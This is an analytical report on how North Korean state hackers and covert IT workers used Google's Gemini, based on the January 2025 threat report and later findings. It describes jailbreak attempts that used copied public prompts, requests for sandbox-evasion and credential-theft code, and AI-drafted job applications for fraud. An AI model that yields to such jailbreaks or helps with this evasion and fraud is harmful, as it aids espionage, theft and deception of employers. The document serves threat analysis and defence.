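# North Korean hackers and IT workers on Google's Gemini: the January 2025 report and what followed

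## North Korea's hackers and covert IT workers before the report

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and influence campaigns, published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how government-backed hackers had used Gemini, Google's AI assistant. GTIG found that nine North Korean groups had used Gemini to research targets, ask for help with code and draft job applications. It judged that Gemini made government-backed hackers faster but did not give them new capabilities. How much a chatbot could help North Korea's hackers and covert IT workers depends on what they could already do without one.

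### What the hacking is for

North Korea's state hackers collect intelligence and raise money, and several groups do both. The money matters because UN sanctions have restricted the country's ordinary sources of foreign currency.

*Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023), published by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, maps North Korea's hacking groups. It describes APT43 as an intelligence arm of the leadership and something like a replacement for embassies. (APT, for advanced persistent threat, is the usual label for a government-backed hacking group.) APT43 targets government offices, academics and think tanks in South Korea and the United States that deal with the Korean peninsula, often by impersonating someone the target would answer. The Japan Times (2023) reported that North Korean operators had posed as journalists,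 elite universities and diplomatic figures. Another group, Andariel, looks for defence, aerospace and nuclear information that North Korea can use to build weapons. APT37 mostly spies on South Korean targets and on defectors.

Other groups, among them TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, steal cryptocurrency. Barnhart and colleagues thought that these specialists emerged after the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which brought North Korea notoriety and showed how hard ordinary currency is to steal and launder. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published in October 2026, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that North Korea had taken $12.8 billion in 100 thefts since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

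Half of that total comes from one theft. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, most of it within some 20 minutes. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). The Secret Service made the same accusation that weekend, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). On the day of the FBI's statement, President Trump said he did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). If the FBI is wrong, TRM's total would still be about $6.4 billion. Analysts expect at least part of the money to pay for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and conventional forces.

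In practice, North Korea's espionage groups also steal. Barnhart and colleagues believed that the border closures of 2020 cut some operators off from the regime's support and left them to fund themselves. Andariel extorted hospitals with its own malware and spent the proceeds on espionage, while APT43 stole and laundered cryptocurrency to cover its running costs. In *APT45*, Long, Johnson and colleagues (2024) described a group that had spied since 2009 and later made a similar move into crime for profit.

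In a July 2023 paper hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), US intelligence listed the main ways North Korean hackers get into their targets' systems. The hackers buy software vulnerabilities from brokers or steal them from security researchers. They also break into software suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. But they rely heavily on spear phishing, meaning messages written for a particular person or firm, with a job offer, an investment or a payroll matter as bait. A single employee who opens a malicious file can expose the keys to a company's crypto wallets.

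### How the IT worker scheme works

North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers with foreign companies under false identities and taking their wages. Barnhart and colleagues described thousands of skilled workers, some inside North Korea and some abroad, and cited the US Treasury as saying that most of them answer to the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department. The workers mostly do real work, so a company may get the software it paid for and never learn who wrote it.

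According to the IC3 paper, a North Korean IT worker looking for jobs first buys another person's account or hires a stand-in, then submits forged or altered documents to a freelance platform and a digital payment service. The worker usually claims to live in North America, China, Eastern Europe, Japan or South Korea, and then applies for many jobs. Warning signs for platforms include accounts that bid on large numbers of projects, documents that repeat the same template, and portfolio websites with very little on them.

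Video interviews are hard to fake, so North Korean IT workers used accomplices to get through them. Two South Korean researchers, Yena Kim and Donghee Kim, described the method in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The accomplice appeared on camera while the North Korean worker claimed technical trouble and moved the conversation to the phone or to text chat. If the employer wanted a practical demonstration, the worker sometimes took remote control of the accomplice's computer and did the task.

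The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A helper in the United States receives it and keeps it online, often alongside many others, so investigators call such an address a laptop farm. The worker logs in from abroad, but the connection appears to the employer to come from the right country. One team can hold jobs at several companies at once. The employer pays the wages into an account under the false identity, and accomplices launder the money and pass it on. US intelligence noted that the workers prefer cryptocurrency and payment services linked to China, which help them avoid identity checks.

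Some workers also steal from their employers or extort them. CSIS described workers who copied confidential data, left hidden ways back into the network, or threatened after being fired to leak what they had taken. In Serbia, one worker stole about $175,000 in cryptocurrency from their employer. Workers have also shared their access with the state's hackers, so a company that employs a fake developer may face a network intrusion as well as a sanctions violation.

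Only some of this work requires good English. Other people can supply the documents, appear on camera, sign for the laptop and move the money. The worker still has to write a profile, a CV, cover letters and project bids, answer questions in a chat interview, and then write to managers and colleagues for as long as the job lasts, all in the voice of the person he or she claims to be. Interviewing by chat instead of video hides the worker's face and accent but makes the writing matter more. Spear phishing depends on the same skill. A language model has an obvious use in these tasks, and GTIG later found that the drafts North Korean users requested from Gemini included job applications.

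CSIS put the IT worker scheme's income at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024, without saying where the estimate came from. The blockchain firm Chainalysis counted $2.02 billion in North Korean crypto theft in 2025, up 51 percent from 2024, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). That implies about $1.3 billion in 2024, so the IT workers would have earned between a quarter and three fifths as much as the hackers stole that year.

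Official figures are firmer but cover single networks. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of two Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, on charges of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors alleged the two had helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 US companies in 17 states, including healthcare, cybersecurity, retail and manufacturing firms. That is a little over $40,000 per company, so such a network needs many employers, and many applications, to earn a significant sum. The department also disclosed that agents had seized 187 laptops and other devices in September raids on more than 40 homes in Texas. It did not answer Greig's question about whether the raids and the arrests were connected. No court had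 convicted either man at the time of the announcement.

### How Google and Microsoft name the groups

Hackers do not identify themselves, so each security company sorts the intrusions it sees into clusters and gives the clusters its own names. Google's analysts start with a UNC number, for "uncategorized". If the evidence becomes strong enough to tie the activity to a defined group of people, they turn the cluster into a named group, with an APT number if a government backs it. Mandiant tracked APT43 from 2018 before naming it, according to iTnews' *Mandiant names APT43 group as North Korean operation*. For less certain links, Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "suspected" for high or moderate confidence that an activity belongs to a group, and "possible association" for low confidence.

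Microsoft names groups after weather, with a family name for each country. North Korea's is Sleet. Microsoft labels a cluster that its analysts have not yet firmly identified with the word Storm and a four-digit number.

Barnhart and colleagues warned that Google's groups were unlikely to match other companies' groups exactly, because each company sees different victims and draws its boundaries differently. North Korean groups are especially hard to match because they share tools and infrastructure, and Mandiant suspected that some operators even share workstations. The table matches the relevant names using Mandiant's descriptions, Microsoft's April 2026 list and an older version of that list.

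| Google name | Microsoft name | Other public name | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT43 | Emerald Sleet | Kimsuky | Partial. Mandiant equates APT43 with Kimsuky, which Microsoft lists under Emerald Sleet. Microsoft lists APT43 itself under another group, Opal Sleet. |
| APT45 | Onyx Sleet | Andariel | Listed by Microsoft |
| UNC2970 | Diamond Sleet | Lazarus (for Diamond Sleet) | Unconfirmed. Microsoft lists Diamond Sleet as Lazarus and does not list UNC2970. |
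| UNC4899 | Jade Sleet | TraderTraitor | Listed in Microsoft's older version only |
| UNC1069 | Sapphire Sleet | CryptoCore, BlueNoroff | Listed by Microsoft |
| None listed | Coral Sleet | Storm-1877 | No Google equivalent |
| None listed | Jasper Sleet | Storm-0287 | No Google equivalent |

Matching APT43 to Emerald Sleet requires the most care because Microsoft and OpenAI wrote about Emerald Sleet in 2024, and Google wrote about APT43 a year later. The two names cover much of the same activity, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

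Google has since changed how it names these groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives North Korean groups the second name Neptune, so APT45 is now Grass Neptune and UNC1069 is Midnight Neptune. The published selection of new names does not include APT43, UNC2970 or UNC4899, and Google still uses UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation. Reports from 2025 use the older names.

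### What was known of AI use before January 2025

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, jointly named five hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models: two Chinese, one Iranian, one Russian and the North Korean group Emerald Sleet. The details are in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Microsoft already tracked the servers and accounts that known hacking groups used. It passed what it saw to OpenAI, which looked for the same actors among its users and closed their accounts.

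During 2023, Emerald Sleet's operators had written to prominent experts on North Korea, posing as academic institutions and charities to get them to share their views on foreign policy. The operators asked the models to identify think tanks, government bodies and individual experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear programme. They also had the models draft text that Microsoft thought would probably be used in phishing emails.

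Emerald Sleet's technical requests were modest. Its operators asked about publicly known software flaws, including Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool. They also wanted help with basic scripts, such as one to pick out certain user events on a computer, and with faults in web technology. Microsoft described no refusals of Emerald Sleet's requests, most of which would have looked ordinary coming from a student or a system administrator. The one refusal it described came after the Chinese group Salmon Typhoon asked a model for help with malicious code.

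Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had not yet seen the hackers' use of AI produce particularly novel attack techniques, or any significant attack that used the models they monitored. OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4, then its leading model, with outside security experts and found that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond those of publicly available non-AI tools. OpenAI thought the five groups' behaviour was consistent with that result.

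That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2024, but the evidence was narrow. The investigation started from infrastructure that Microsoft already associated with known groups, so it was unlikely to find anyone else. OpenAI tested cybersecurity tasks, but much of the help Emerald Sleet wanted was with research and writing. Microsoft noted that language help would attract hackers who rely on false correspondence, but neither company discussed the IT workers, who had at least as much use for it.

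## What Google found North Korean users asking Gemini

### How Google identified the users

GTIG published its findings on 29 January 2025, according to Google's *AI and security* (2025), which announced them alongside recommendations for policymakers. The unit combines two older teams, Mandiant Intelligence and the Threat Analysis Group, and signed the report collectively. On the same day, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, cited the findings in *AI and the future of national security* while arguing that the US government should help American AI companies keep their lead. Google therefore had an interest in defending Gemini and promoting its policy position, and outsiders cannot check the prompts.

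Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers the web version of the Gemini chatbot. GTIG already tracked hacking groups through technical signals and the infrastructure they use. It looked for the same traces in activity on Google's own services to find Gemini users it could tie to those groups. Analysts then reviewed those users' prompts with the help of a language model. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, likewise wrote that Google's analysts track known hackers, then investigate how those hackers try to use Gemini. A Google spokesperson said the research took place over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Google did not give the dates of the first and last prompts.

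A search for suspicious prompts would probably have missed much of what the North Koreans typed, because it would have looked innocent coming from anyone else. Starting from the user avoids that problem, but it could have missed a North Korean hacker with a new account and an unfamiliar connection, or an IT worker using someone else's account through a laptop in the United States. Microsoft and OpenAI's work in early 2024 had the same limitation.

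Google did not list the signals it relied on, which is understandable because hackers would learn to avoid them. It also did not state how confident it was in each match, how many prompts a person read, or how often the language model misclassified a prompt.

The table shows how many groups Google counted for each of the four countries it discussed in detail. Influence groups try to sway online audiences by deception, for example with networks of fake accounts.

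| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | Volume of use by hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 | The heaviest |
| China | More than 20 | 3 | High |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | No figure |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | Limited |

The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) put the total at more than 57 "threat actors" from the four countries. That matches the sum of the two columns, so it includes propagandists as well as hackers. In all, Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini.

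The count of nine groups gives little idea of how much they used Gemini, since a group that asked one question would count the same as one that used it every day. Google did not publish the number of North Korean prompts, accounts or people, and it did not name any of the nine groups. It attributed over 30 percent of the Iranian hackers' use to one group, APT42, but gave no such breakdown for North Korea. Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* described both North Korean and Russian use as more limited. Google did rank Iran and China highest, but it called only the Russian hackers' use limited.

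Microsoft and OpenAI named one North Korean group in February 2024, and Google counted nine less than a year later. The two counts come from different companies watching different chatbots, so they do not measure growth.

### Research on targets and other subjects

Many of the North Korean requests were for information about organisations. Users asked about companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, which Google did not list, and about the South Korean and US militaries, defence contractors and German defence organisations. They also asked about US military operations in South Korea. Google noted that these were typical North Korean targets.

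One group asked about companies and organisations across a range of industries and regions. Some of these were organisations it also tried to attack with phishing messages and malware, in campaigns that Google detected and disrupted. This is the closest link in the North Korean findings between a prompt and a real operation. Google did not say whether the questions came before or after the attacks, so the group may have been preparing them or returning to the same organisations after failing to get in. Google also did not describe Gemini's answers.

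According to Google, North Korean hackers asked Gemini for the locations and security status of South Korea's nuclear plants, and for recent news about them. Gemini replied with public information that Google considered easy to find online. North Korean users also asked about industrial networks and operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power stations.

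There is little evidence that those two interests together indicate preparation for sabotage. Google listed them as separate topics and did not attribute them to the same group. It described South Korean nuclear technology as being of strategic interest to the North Korean government, and ordinary intelligence gathering would explain the questions just as well.

Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*, highlighted even broader research into the cyber forces of foreign militaries and historic cyber events, including major computer worms, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. None of these topics points to a particular victim, and a trainee or staff analyst might study any of them.

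North Korean users also looked for free web hosting providers. Google classed this as research into possible infrastructure for attacks. Hackers need somewhere to host a fake login page or a file for the victim to download, and a free service leaves no payment for investigators to trace. Google did not say whether the groups had either use in mind.

Google said that North Korean hackers had researched cryptocurrency, which North Korea steals in large amounts, but didn't say what they had asked. The questions could have been about how an exchange stores its keys, how to launder stolen coins, or what a coin was worth that day. Computer Weekly wrote that the North Koreans' topics included "the theft of cryptocurrency assets", which is a reasonable guess about their motive but goes beyond what Google reported.

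### Code and evasion

Google described two sets of coding requests in some detail. Each set came from a single group, but Google did not say whether the same group made both.

In the first set, a group asked for a program to record from a webcam. Such code could be used in a video-calling application or in spyware, and Google placed the request at the malware-preparation stage in its chart of the attack lifecycle. Gemini supplied several versions, but the group kept trying, which Google took as a possible sign of frustration with the answers. That would suggest the code did not do what the group wanted, although Google did not report whether any version worked.

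The same group asked Gemini for two configuration files for a website. One was meant to keep search engines' crawlers away, and the other would redirect most requests. Plenty of legitimate site owners use both, but the files would also suit someone who wanted to keep a phishing site out of search results. Google did not say what the site was for or how Gemini replied.

The second set concerned avoiding detection. Security companies often open a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can safely watch what it does. The sandbox is usually a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and malware that recognises one can stay inactive until the analysis ends. A North Korean group asked Gemini for code to detect virtual machines, including those made with Microsoft's Hyper-V, and Gemini provided short pieces of code that ran simple checks.

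That group also asked for help with errors in a program that used AES, a standard method of encryption. Malware authors use encryption to hide their code or the files they steal, but banks and messaging services also use it to protect data, so the request alone is weak evidence of malicious intent. The group also asked whether Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, could obtain a system password on Windows 11, which is harder to explain innocently. Google did not publish Gemini's reply to either request.

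Several other requests concerned Google's own products. North Korean users researched advanced ways to phish Gmail account holders and sought scripts to steal data from already hacked Gmail accounts. They also asked Gemini to rewrite part of a Chrome infostealer, a program that steals data saved in the browser, in another programming language.

They also wanted to understand a Chrome extension for parental controls that could take screenshots and record keystrokes, which are also useful for spying. Other users asked for pieces of code for a Chrome extension and for ways around the restrictions on Google Voice, an internet phone service. Google also listed a request, not specific to its products, for help automating logins to compromised accounts, and it named "malware development" and "evasion techniques" as uses.

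Google reported that hackers' attempts to abuse its products had failed, but it made that statement about all countries together and did not go through the North Korean requests one by one. It described Gemini's replies to only three specific North Korean requests, all of which Gemini answered: the questions about nuclear plants, the webcam program and the checks for virtual machines. Elsewhere, Google described some refusals in detail, including failed jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), but it did not attribute any of them to a North Korean group.

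### Job applications

The requests that drew the most attention were about employment rather than hacking. One North Korea-backed group had Gemini draft cover letters and proposals for work, and asked about average salaries for particular jobs and about jobs on LinkedIn. Google's list of North Korean uses also includes a question about the best Discord servers for freelancers, group chats where they find work and trade advice. Google described another use once as "overseas employee exchanges" and once as an exchange with overseas employees, which could mean a staff exchange programme or a conversation with colleagues abroad.

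According to Google, North Korean users had Gemini write cover letters from job postings. An applicant can paste in an advertisement and get back a letter in fluent English that answers it point by point. This saves some time for someone applying for one job, but much more for an IT worker applying for many jobs at once under several names, because each advertisement calls for a different letter.

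Some press accounts described these requests inaccurately. Analytics India Magazine's *AI is Not a Game Changer for Threat Actors Yet, Says Google* reported that the North Koreans had created fake CVs, but Google mentioned cover letters and proposals, not CVs. The difference matters because a prompt asking for a CV with an invented education and career could itself be evidence of fraud, while a request for a cover letter need not contain anything false.

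Google inferred the link to the IT worker scheme from who was asking, and called it likely. It acknowledged that many of the topics would be common for anyone looking for a job. But GTIG had tied the user to a North Korea-backed group, and people who work for the North Korean state do not normally apply for freelance work at Western companies on their own account. The IT worker scheme, which Google said had affected hundreds of US companies, was an obvious explanation for an otherwise ordinary request from such a user.

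The argument is persuasive, but it relies heavily on GTIG's match between the user and the group. If GTIG made a mistake in that match, the prompts alone would be almost no evidence. Google did not report that it found any of the letters in a real application, or that anyone who used Gemini this way got a job.

Some of the questions may have another explanation. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that posed as corporate recruiters and used Gemini to look up technical job roles and salaries. A fake recruiter and a fake applicant would both want to know what a job pays. But a recruiter has little use for a cover letter or a job proposal, so those requests are much stronger evidence of the IT worker scheme than the salary questions are.

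Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* presented the link between these requests and IT worker schemes as fact, calling help for the schemes a core focus of North Korean use. Google may have encouraged this reading. Its text uses "likely" each time it makes the link, but its summary list puts the same requests under the unqualified heading "Enabling clandestine IT worker scheme". The Hacker News kept "likely" when it quoted the passage.

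It is also unclear from the prompts alone who made the requests, since North Korea's hackers and IT workers sometimes share access. Google attributed the requests to a North Korean APT group, but elsewhere wrote about "DPRK IT Workers" as a separate group. The user may have been an IT worker whose team Google counted among the nine groups. Alternatively, a hacking group may have been helping the workers or looking for a job that would give it access to a company's network.

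### Other AI tools

Google also found that North Korean IT workers had accounts with two other AI services, Monica and Ahrefs, which it described as writing aids that could help people who lacked fluent English. Google did not see what the workers wrote with them, but the accounts support the inference from the Gemini prompts because they show that people Google had identified as IT workers were using similar tools.

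The workers also had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models. Google did not say whether any of them had done paid work there. If they had, a company may have trained its models partly on answers that North Koreans wrote or graded under false names.

In one case, a suspected IT worker's profile picture closely resembled several different images on the internet, which suggested to Google that someone had made it with a manipulation tool. A face assembled from several sources is harder to trace than a stolen photograph because an employer who searches for the image may not find an exact copy under another name. Google did not identify the tool, and ordinary photo-editing software could also have produced such a picture.

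APT43, an espionage group, was the only North Korean hacking group Google named in its discussion of AI use. Google detected APT43 members visiting several public chatbots but could not tell why. Based on the group's past work, it thought they might use the chatbots to write phishing messages, build up a friendly correspondence with a target, or help with malicious scripts.

APT43 members mentioned chatbots alongside a Korean phrase that Google translated as "North Korean nuclear issue solution". GTIG concluded from this that the group was using AI for technical research and to analyse public information about South Korea's foreign policy, its military and nuclear issues. That would be normal work for an intelligence service, and it resembles Emerald Sleet's earlier use of OpenAI's models.

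APT43 members also visited several image generators, including some that alter existing pictures and others that create realistic portraits of people who do not exist. The group has a clear need for such portraits because, according to Mandiant's *APT43*, it creates numerous false personas to deceive its targets, along with cover identities for buying tools and infrastructure. Google did not report finding any portrait that the group had made with these services.

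## Why Google judged the benefit to attackers limited

### The verdict

Google judged all the government-backed users it had found on Gemini as a group and gave no separate verdict on North Korea. It wrote that they were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". AI let them work "faster and at higher volume", mostly on research, fixing code and writing or adapting text. Google thought that current language models on their own were "unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities" for attackers. That forecast covered only the chatbots of the time, and Google added that new models and agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were appearing daily.

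Google compared AI's usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits made for security professionals who test a client's defences by attacking them. Metasploit offers ready-made attack code for known flaws, and Cobalt Strike controls computers after a break-in. Criminals and spies use both because they save the work of writing such tools. A toolkit can make intrusions much easier even if it contains no secret techniques, so the comparison offers only limited reassurance.

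Google thought AI could help less skilled hackers learn, build tools sooner and adopt existing techniques. A beginner who learns from a chatbot how malware detects a virtual machine gains a new ability, even though other hackers have had it for years. So "novel" in Google's verdict has to mean new to the world rather than to the user. In a statement to TechTarget that supports this reading, Google said GTIG had seen hackers research already public techniques and software flaws, but had not seen them use Gemini to develop new attack techniques.

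Later readers discuss this question in terms of uplift, a word Google did not use. Uplift is what an actor can do with an AI model beyond what the same actor could do with search engines, public tools and its own skill. A hacker can gain a lot of uplift without inventing new techniques, so their absence does not show how much Gemini helped.

### Google's grounds

Google pointed out that Gemini had answered questions about South Korea's nuclear plants with public information. That is good evidence that Gemini revealed no secrets, but weaker evidence that the answers were no help to the hackers, because reconnaissance consists largely of collecting public facts. A hacker who reads little English may also get more from a summary in Korean than from English search results. Google did not report what language the North Koreans wrote in or how much time they saved.

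Gemini's help with code was basic too. For example, it supplied code to check for virtual machines, which a competent programmer could have found or written. Still, a hacker can ask for one simple piece at a time and combine the pieces elsewhere, so each request to Gemini would look harmless.

Google said that when users asked for more elaborate or openly malicious help, Gemini declined or gave only safe, general advice. Google did not publish how many requests Gemini blocked and how many it answered. Such safeguards work best against requests that reveal their purpose, and many of the North Korean requests did not.

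Google also reported that every attempt to get around the safeguards had failed. It saw only a handful of jailbreak attempts, and they took little effort. Users copied prompts posted online and added a basic instruction at the end, such as a request for ransomware. Some users reworded a prompt or sent the same one several times.

Google described one case involving a government-backed group, without naming the country. The group pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini and asked for help with coding tasks. Gemini wrote Python code to convert data from one text format to another, but gave a safety response when the group asked for the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language common in malware. The group also used another public jailbreak to ask for a tool for flooding a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group left the session.

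The refusal over VBScript probably did little to hinder the group, because it already had the Python version and could have translated it by hand or with another model. The failed jailbreaks are good evidence that Gemini could resist crude attempts, but weak evidence of how it would have responded to a skilled and persistent one, because Google saw none. Attackers who left a session may also have continued the task elsewhere. Google described a growing underground market in 2023 and 2024 for chatbots sold as having no restrictions, including WormGPT and FraudGPT.

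Finally, Google had not seen hackers get better at bypassing its own defences. Google was well placed to judge this, since it can see whether attacks on Gmail succeed. But much of North Korea's income depends on getting past other organisations' defences. An IT worker has to convince an employer, and a crypto thief has to get into an exchange or a wallet. Either could become more successful without Google seeing any change in attacks on its products.

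### The code and letters that Gemini did supply

Google also made the stronger claim that Gemini had produced no malware or other content that "could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". That is hard to reconcile with its findings on North Korea. Gemini supplied the webcam program and the checks for virtual machines, both of which could be used in malware. The cover letters are an even clearer problem for the claim, because a fake applicant needs a convincing letter.

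The claim directly follows a description of attempts to abuse Google's own products by phishing Gmail users, building a program to steal data from Chrome, or getting around the checks on new accounts, and it may refer only to those attempts. If so, Google did not contradict itself, because the webcam program, the virtual machine checks and the cover letters were not among them.

The narrower interpretation, limited to Google's products, fits the text better. Google may instead have meant that nothing Gemini produced was harmful on its own. The virtual machine checks, for example, do nothing until someone builds them into malware. But this interpretation doesn't fit the word "plausibly" well, since a campaign can use harmless parts.

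Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told TechTarget that Google's findings matched her own, but that hackers were readily using these models to write code that was not malicious in itself. Her example was a Chinese group that had Gemini write code for reading Windows event logs. She compared this to the way professional testers have long saved time by building on open-source code. If she is right, Gemini could refuse every openly malicious request and still save attackers time.

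Google was also not entirely consistent in its verdict on capabilities. In a passage on North Korean hackers' use of AI tools other than Gemini, it wrote that they probably used AI to improve both their efficiency and their capabilities. It gave no example of an improved capability and may have used the word more loosely there.

### What Google could not measure

Google could see what known hackers typed into Gemini, but seldom what they did next, what they asked other models, or what they typed from accounts it had not identified. Google acknowledged part of this problem in explaining why Russian hackers used Gemini so little. It suggested that they might have been avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian tools or models run on their own machines, or favoring another Western chatbot. Careful North Korean hackers had the same options, and Google knew that APT43 had visited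 several other chatbots. If the most capable operators kept their sensitive work away from Gemini, Google's sample would make hackers' use of AI look simpler than it was.

An estimate of uplift also requires a comparison between people who have the model and similar people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a 2024 experiment on biological threats, 15 teams played the attackers, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. The difference between them was not statistically significant. In a 2026 study, novices with access to newer models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. These results do not carry over to hacking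 or job fraud. Google had no such comparison, so it could observe that hackers used Gemini for routine work but not how much more of it they got done.

Google does have figures of this kind for its own staff. Joyce, who heads its threat intelligence work, wrote in April 2025 that Gemini helped employees write summaries of security incidents 51 percent faster, and that reviewers rated the AI-assisted summaries higher in quality without knowing which ones they were. Google could not have run the same test on North Korean hackers. It could have timed volunteers on similar tasks, such as writing cover letters in a second language, but it reported no such test and did not quantify the "productivity gains" it described.

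Google was also judging its own product. In Google's policy post, Kent Walker concluded from the result that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". That conclusion does not follow, because attackers can gain on defenders just by working faster if the defenders do not speed up as much.

In its favour, Google published unflattering details, including how widely hackers had used Gemini. It also said its findings were consistent with those of its industry peers. When a reporter asked about this, Google clarified that "the categories of activity" matched, according to CSO Online's *Threat actors using Google Gemini to amplify attacks*. Other companies had seen hackers use AI for the same sorts of tasks, but that is not an independent measurement of how much it helped them. OpenAI and Microsoft, whose earlier findings were similar, also sell AI models and have the same interest as Google. Support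 from security firms counts for more. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told TechTarget that his company's findings closely matched Google's and that it had not seen AI create sophisticated or previously unknown malware.

### Why volume matters without new capability

Google's evidence supports its claim that it saw no new attack techniques, but that does not mean the benefit was small. Some operations, including the IT worker scheme, grow mainly by doing the same thing more often.

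A chatbot could increase fraud just by letting an IT worker send more letters, without teaching the worker a new technique. Suppose, as an invented example, that a worker sends 10 tailored letters a day and 1 percent of them lead to a job. The worker can expect 0.1 jobs a day, or one every ten days. If a chatbot lets the worker send 50 letters a day at the same success rate, the expected number rises fivefold, to 0.5 jobs a day, or one every two days.

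This calculation assumes that the time spent writing letters is what limits how many jobs the worker can get. If the worker can manage only one interview a week, extra letters soon stop helping. It also assumes that the success rate stays the same. If employers become suspicious of polished applications and the rate falls to 0.2 percent, 50 letters a day bring in no more jobs than 10 did before. If better English raises the rate to 2 percent, the worker can expect one job a day, a tenfold increase. Google published nothing that shows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

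Two months after the January report, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Google researchers, examined bottlenecks in hacking more directly, looking for difficult phases that AI might automate or simplify. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's records of past intrusions. They also asked experts to estimate the relative resources needed for each phase of historical attacks. By that standard, a model could help attackers a great deal by making a resource-intensive step much easier, even if it produced nothing new.

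Writing may not be the most expensive step for North Korea's IT workers. They also need accomplices to appear on camera and people to host their laptops, and a chatbot that only produces text cannot replace either. It could still help with chat interviews and messages to colleagues, but Google's findings concerned letters, proposals and job research, so they do not directly show that it helped after the application.

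### How people read the verdict in early 2025

The press mostly repeated Google's main conclusion, sometimes after a more dramatic opening. The US international broadcaster VOA (2025) opened by saying that hackers were using Gemini to "supercharge" attacks, then explained in the next paragraph that AI had made them more efficient without much changing the kind of attacks they carried out. CSO Online opened by saying that hackers were using Gemini to expand their capabilities, although Google had said it had not seen this.

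Other outlets were calmer. In the Wall Street Journal, Volz and McMillan wrote that the hackers seemed to treat Gemini "more as a research assistant than a strategic asset". SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) understated the misuse, reporting that Gemini's safeguards had prevented its use for phishing and malware development. Google had described an Iranian group using Gemini to write material for phishing campaigns, as well as the North Korean requests for code.

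Outside experts largely agreed with Google. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told VOA that AI had sped up some tasks and helped foreign hackers write phishing emails, but had not made a fundamental difference. He thought it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in future. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security expected the tools to be about equally useful to both sides, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. That argument fits software flaws better than job fraud. Employers can use AI to screen applications, but they have no single flaw to repair, and stricter screening may also turn away honest applicants.

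The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reached a similar conclusion about online influence campaigns in *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025). It cited its own work on the 2024 US election and an American intelligence assessment that AI had accelerated such campaigns without revolutionising them. The brief dealt with Iran, China and Russia, so it supports the verdict on North Korea only indirectly. Both the institute and Lazzaro, writing in Fortune, warned against complacency. Lazzaro expected AI to change hacking as cloud computing had, by giving attackers new things to exploit as companies adopted it.

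None of these experts rejected Google's judgment, though Delamotte's point about harmless-looking code was the most important qualification. Joyce repeated the judgment in April and wrote that much of the public discussion could feel "overly alarmist". By November, Google (2025) had concluded that hackers were no longer using AI just to be more productive.

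## What later reports showed, 2025 to November 2026

### IT workers who used AI on the job

Google's January findings on the IT workers covered nothing after the job application, but OpenAI soon published evidence about the later stages. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts that appeared to serve a fraudulent employment scheme. The users had its models write CVs, online profiles and cover letters for invented people. Once they seemed to have jobs, they used the models to write code, answer colleagues and make up excuses for avoiding video calls or working odd hours. OpenAI could not establish the users' nationality, but the pattern matched what Microsoft and Google had reported about North Korean workers. In June 2025 OpenAI described further bans, including some on operators who had tried to automate writing CVs to fit particular job advertisements.

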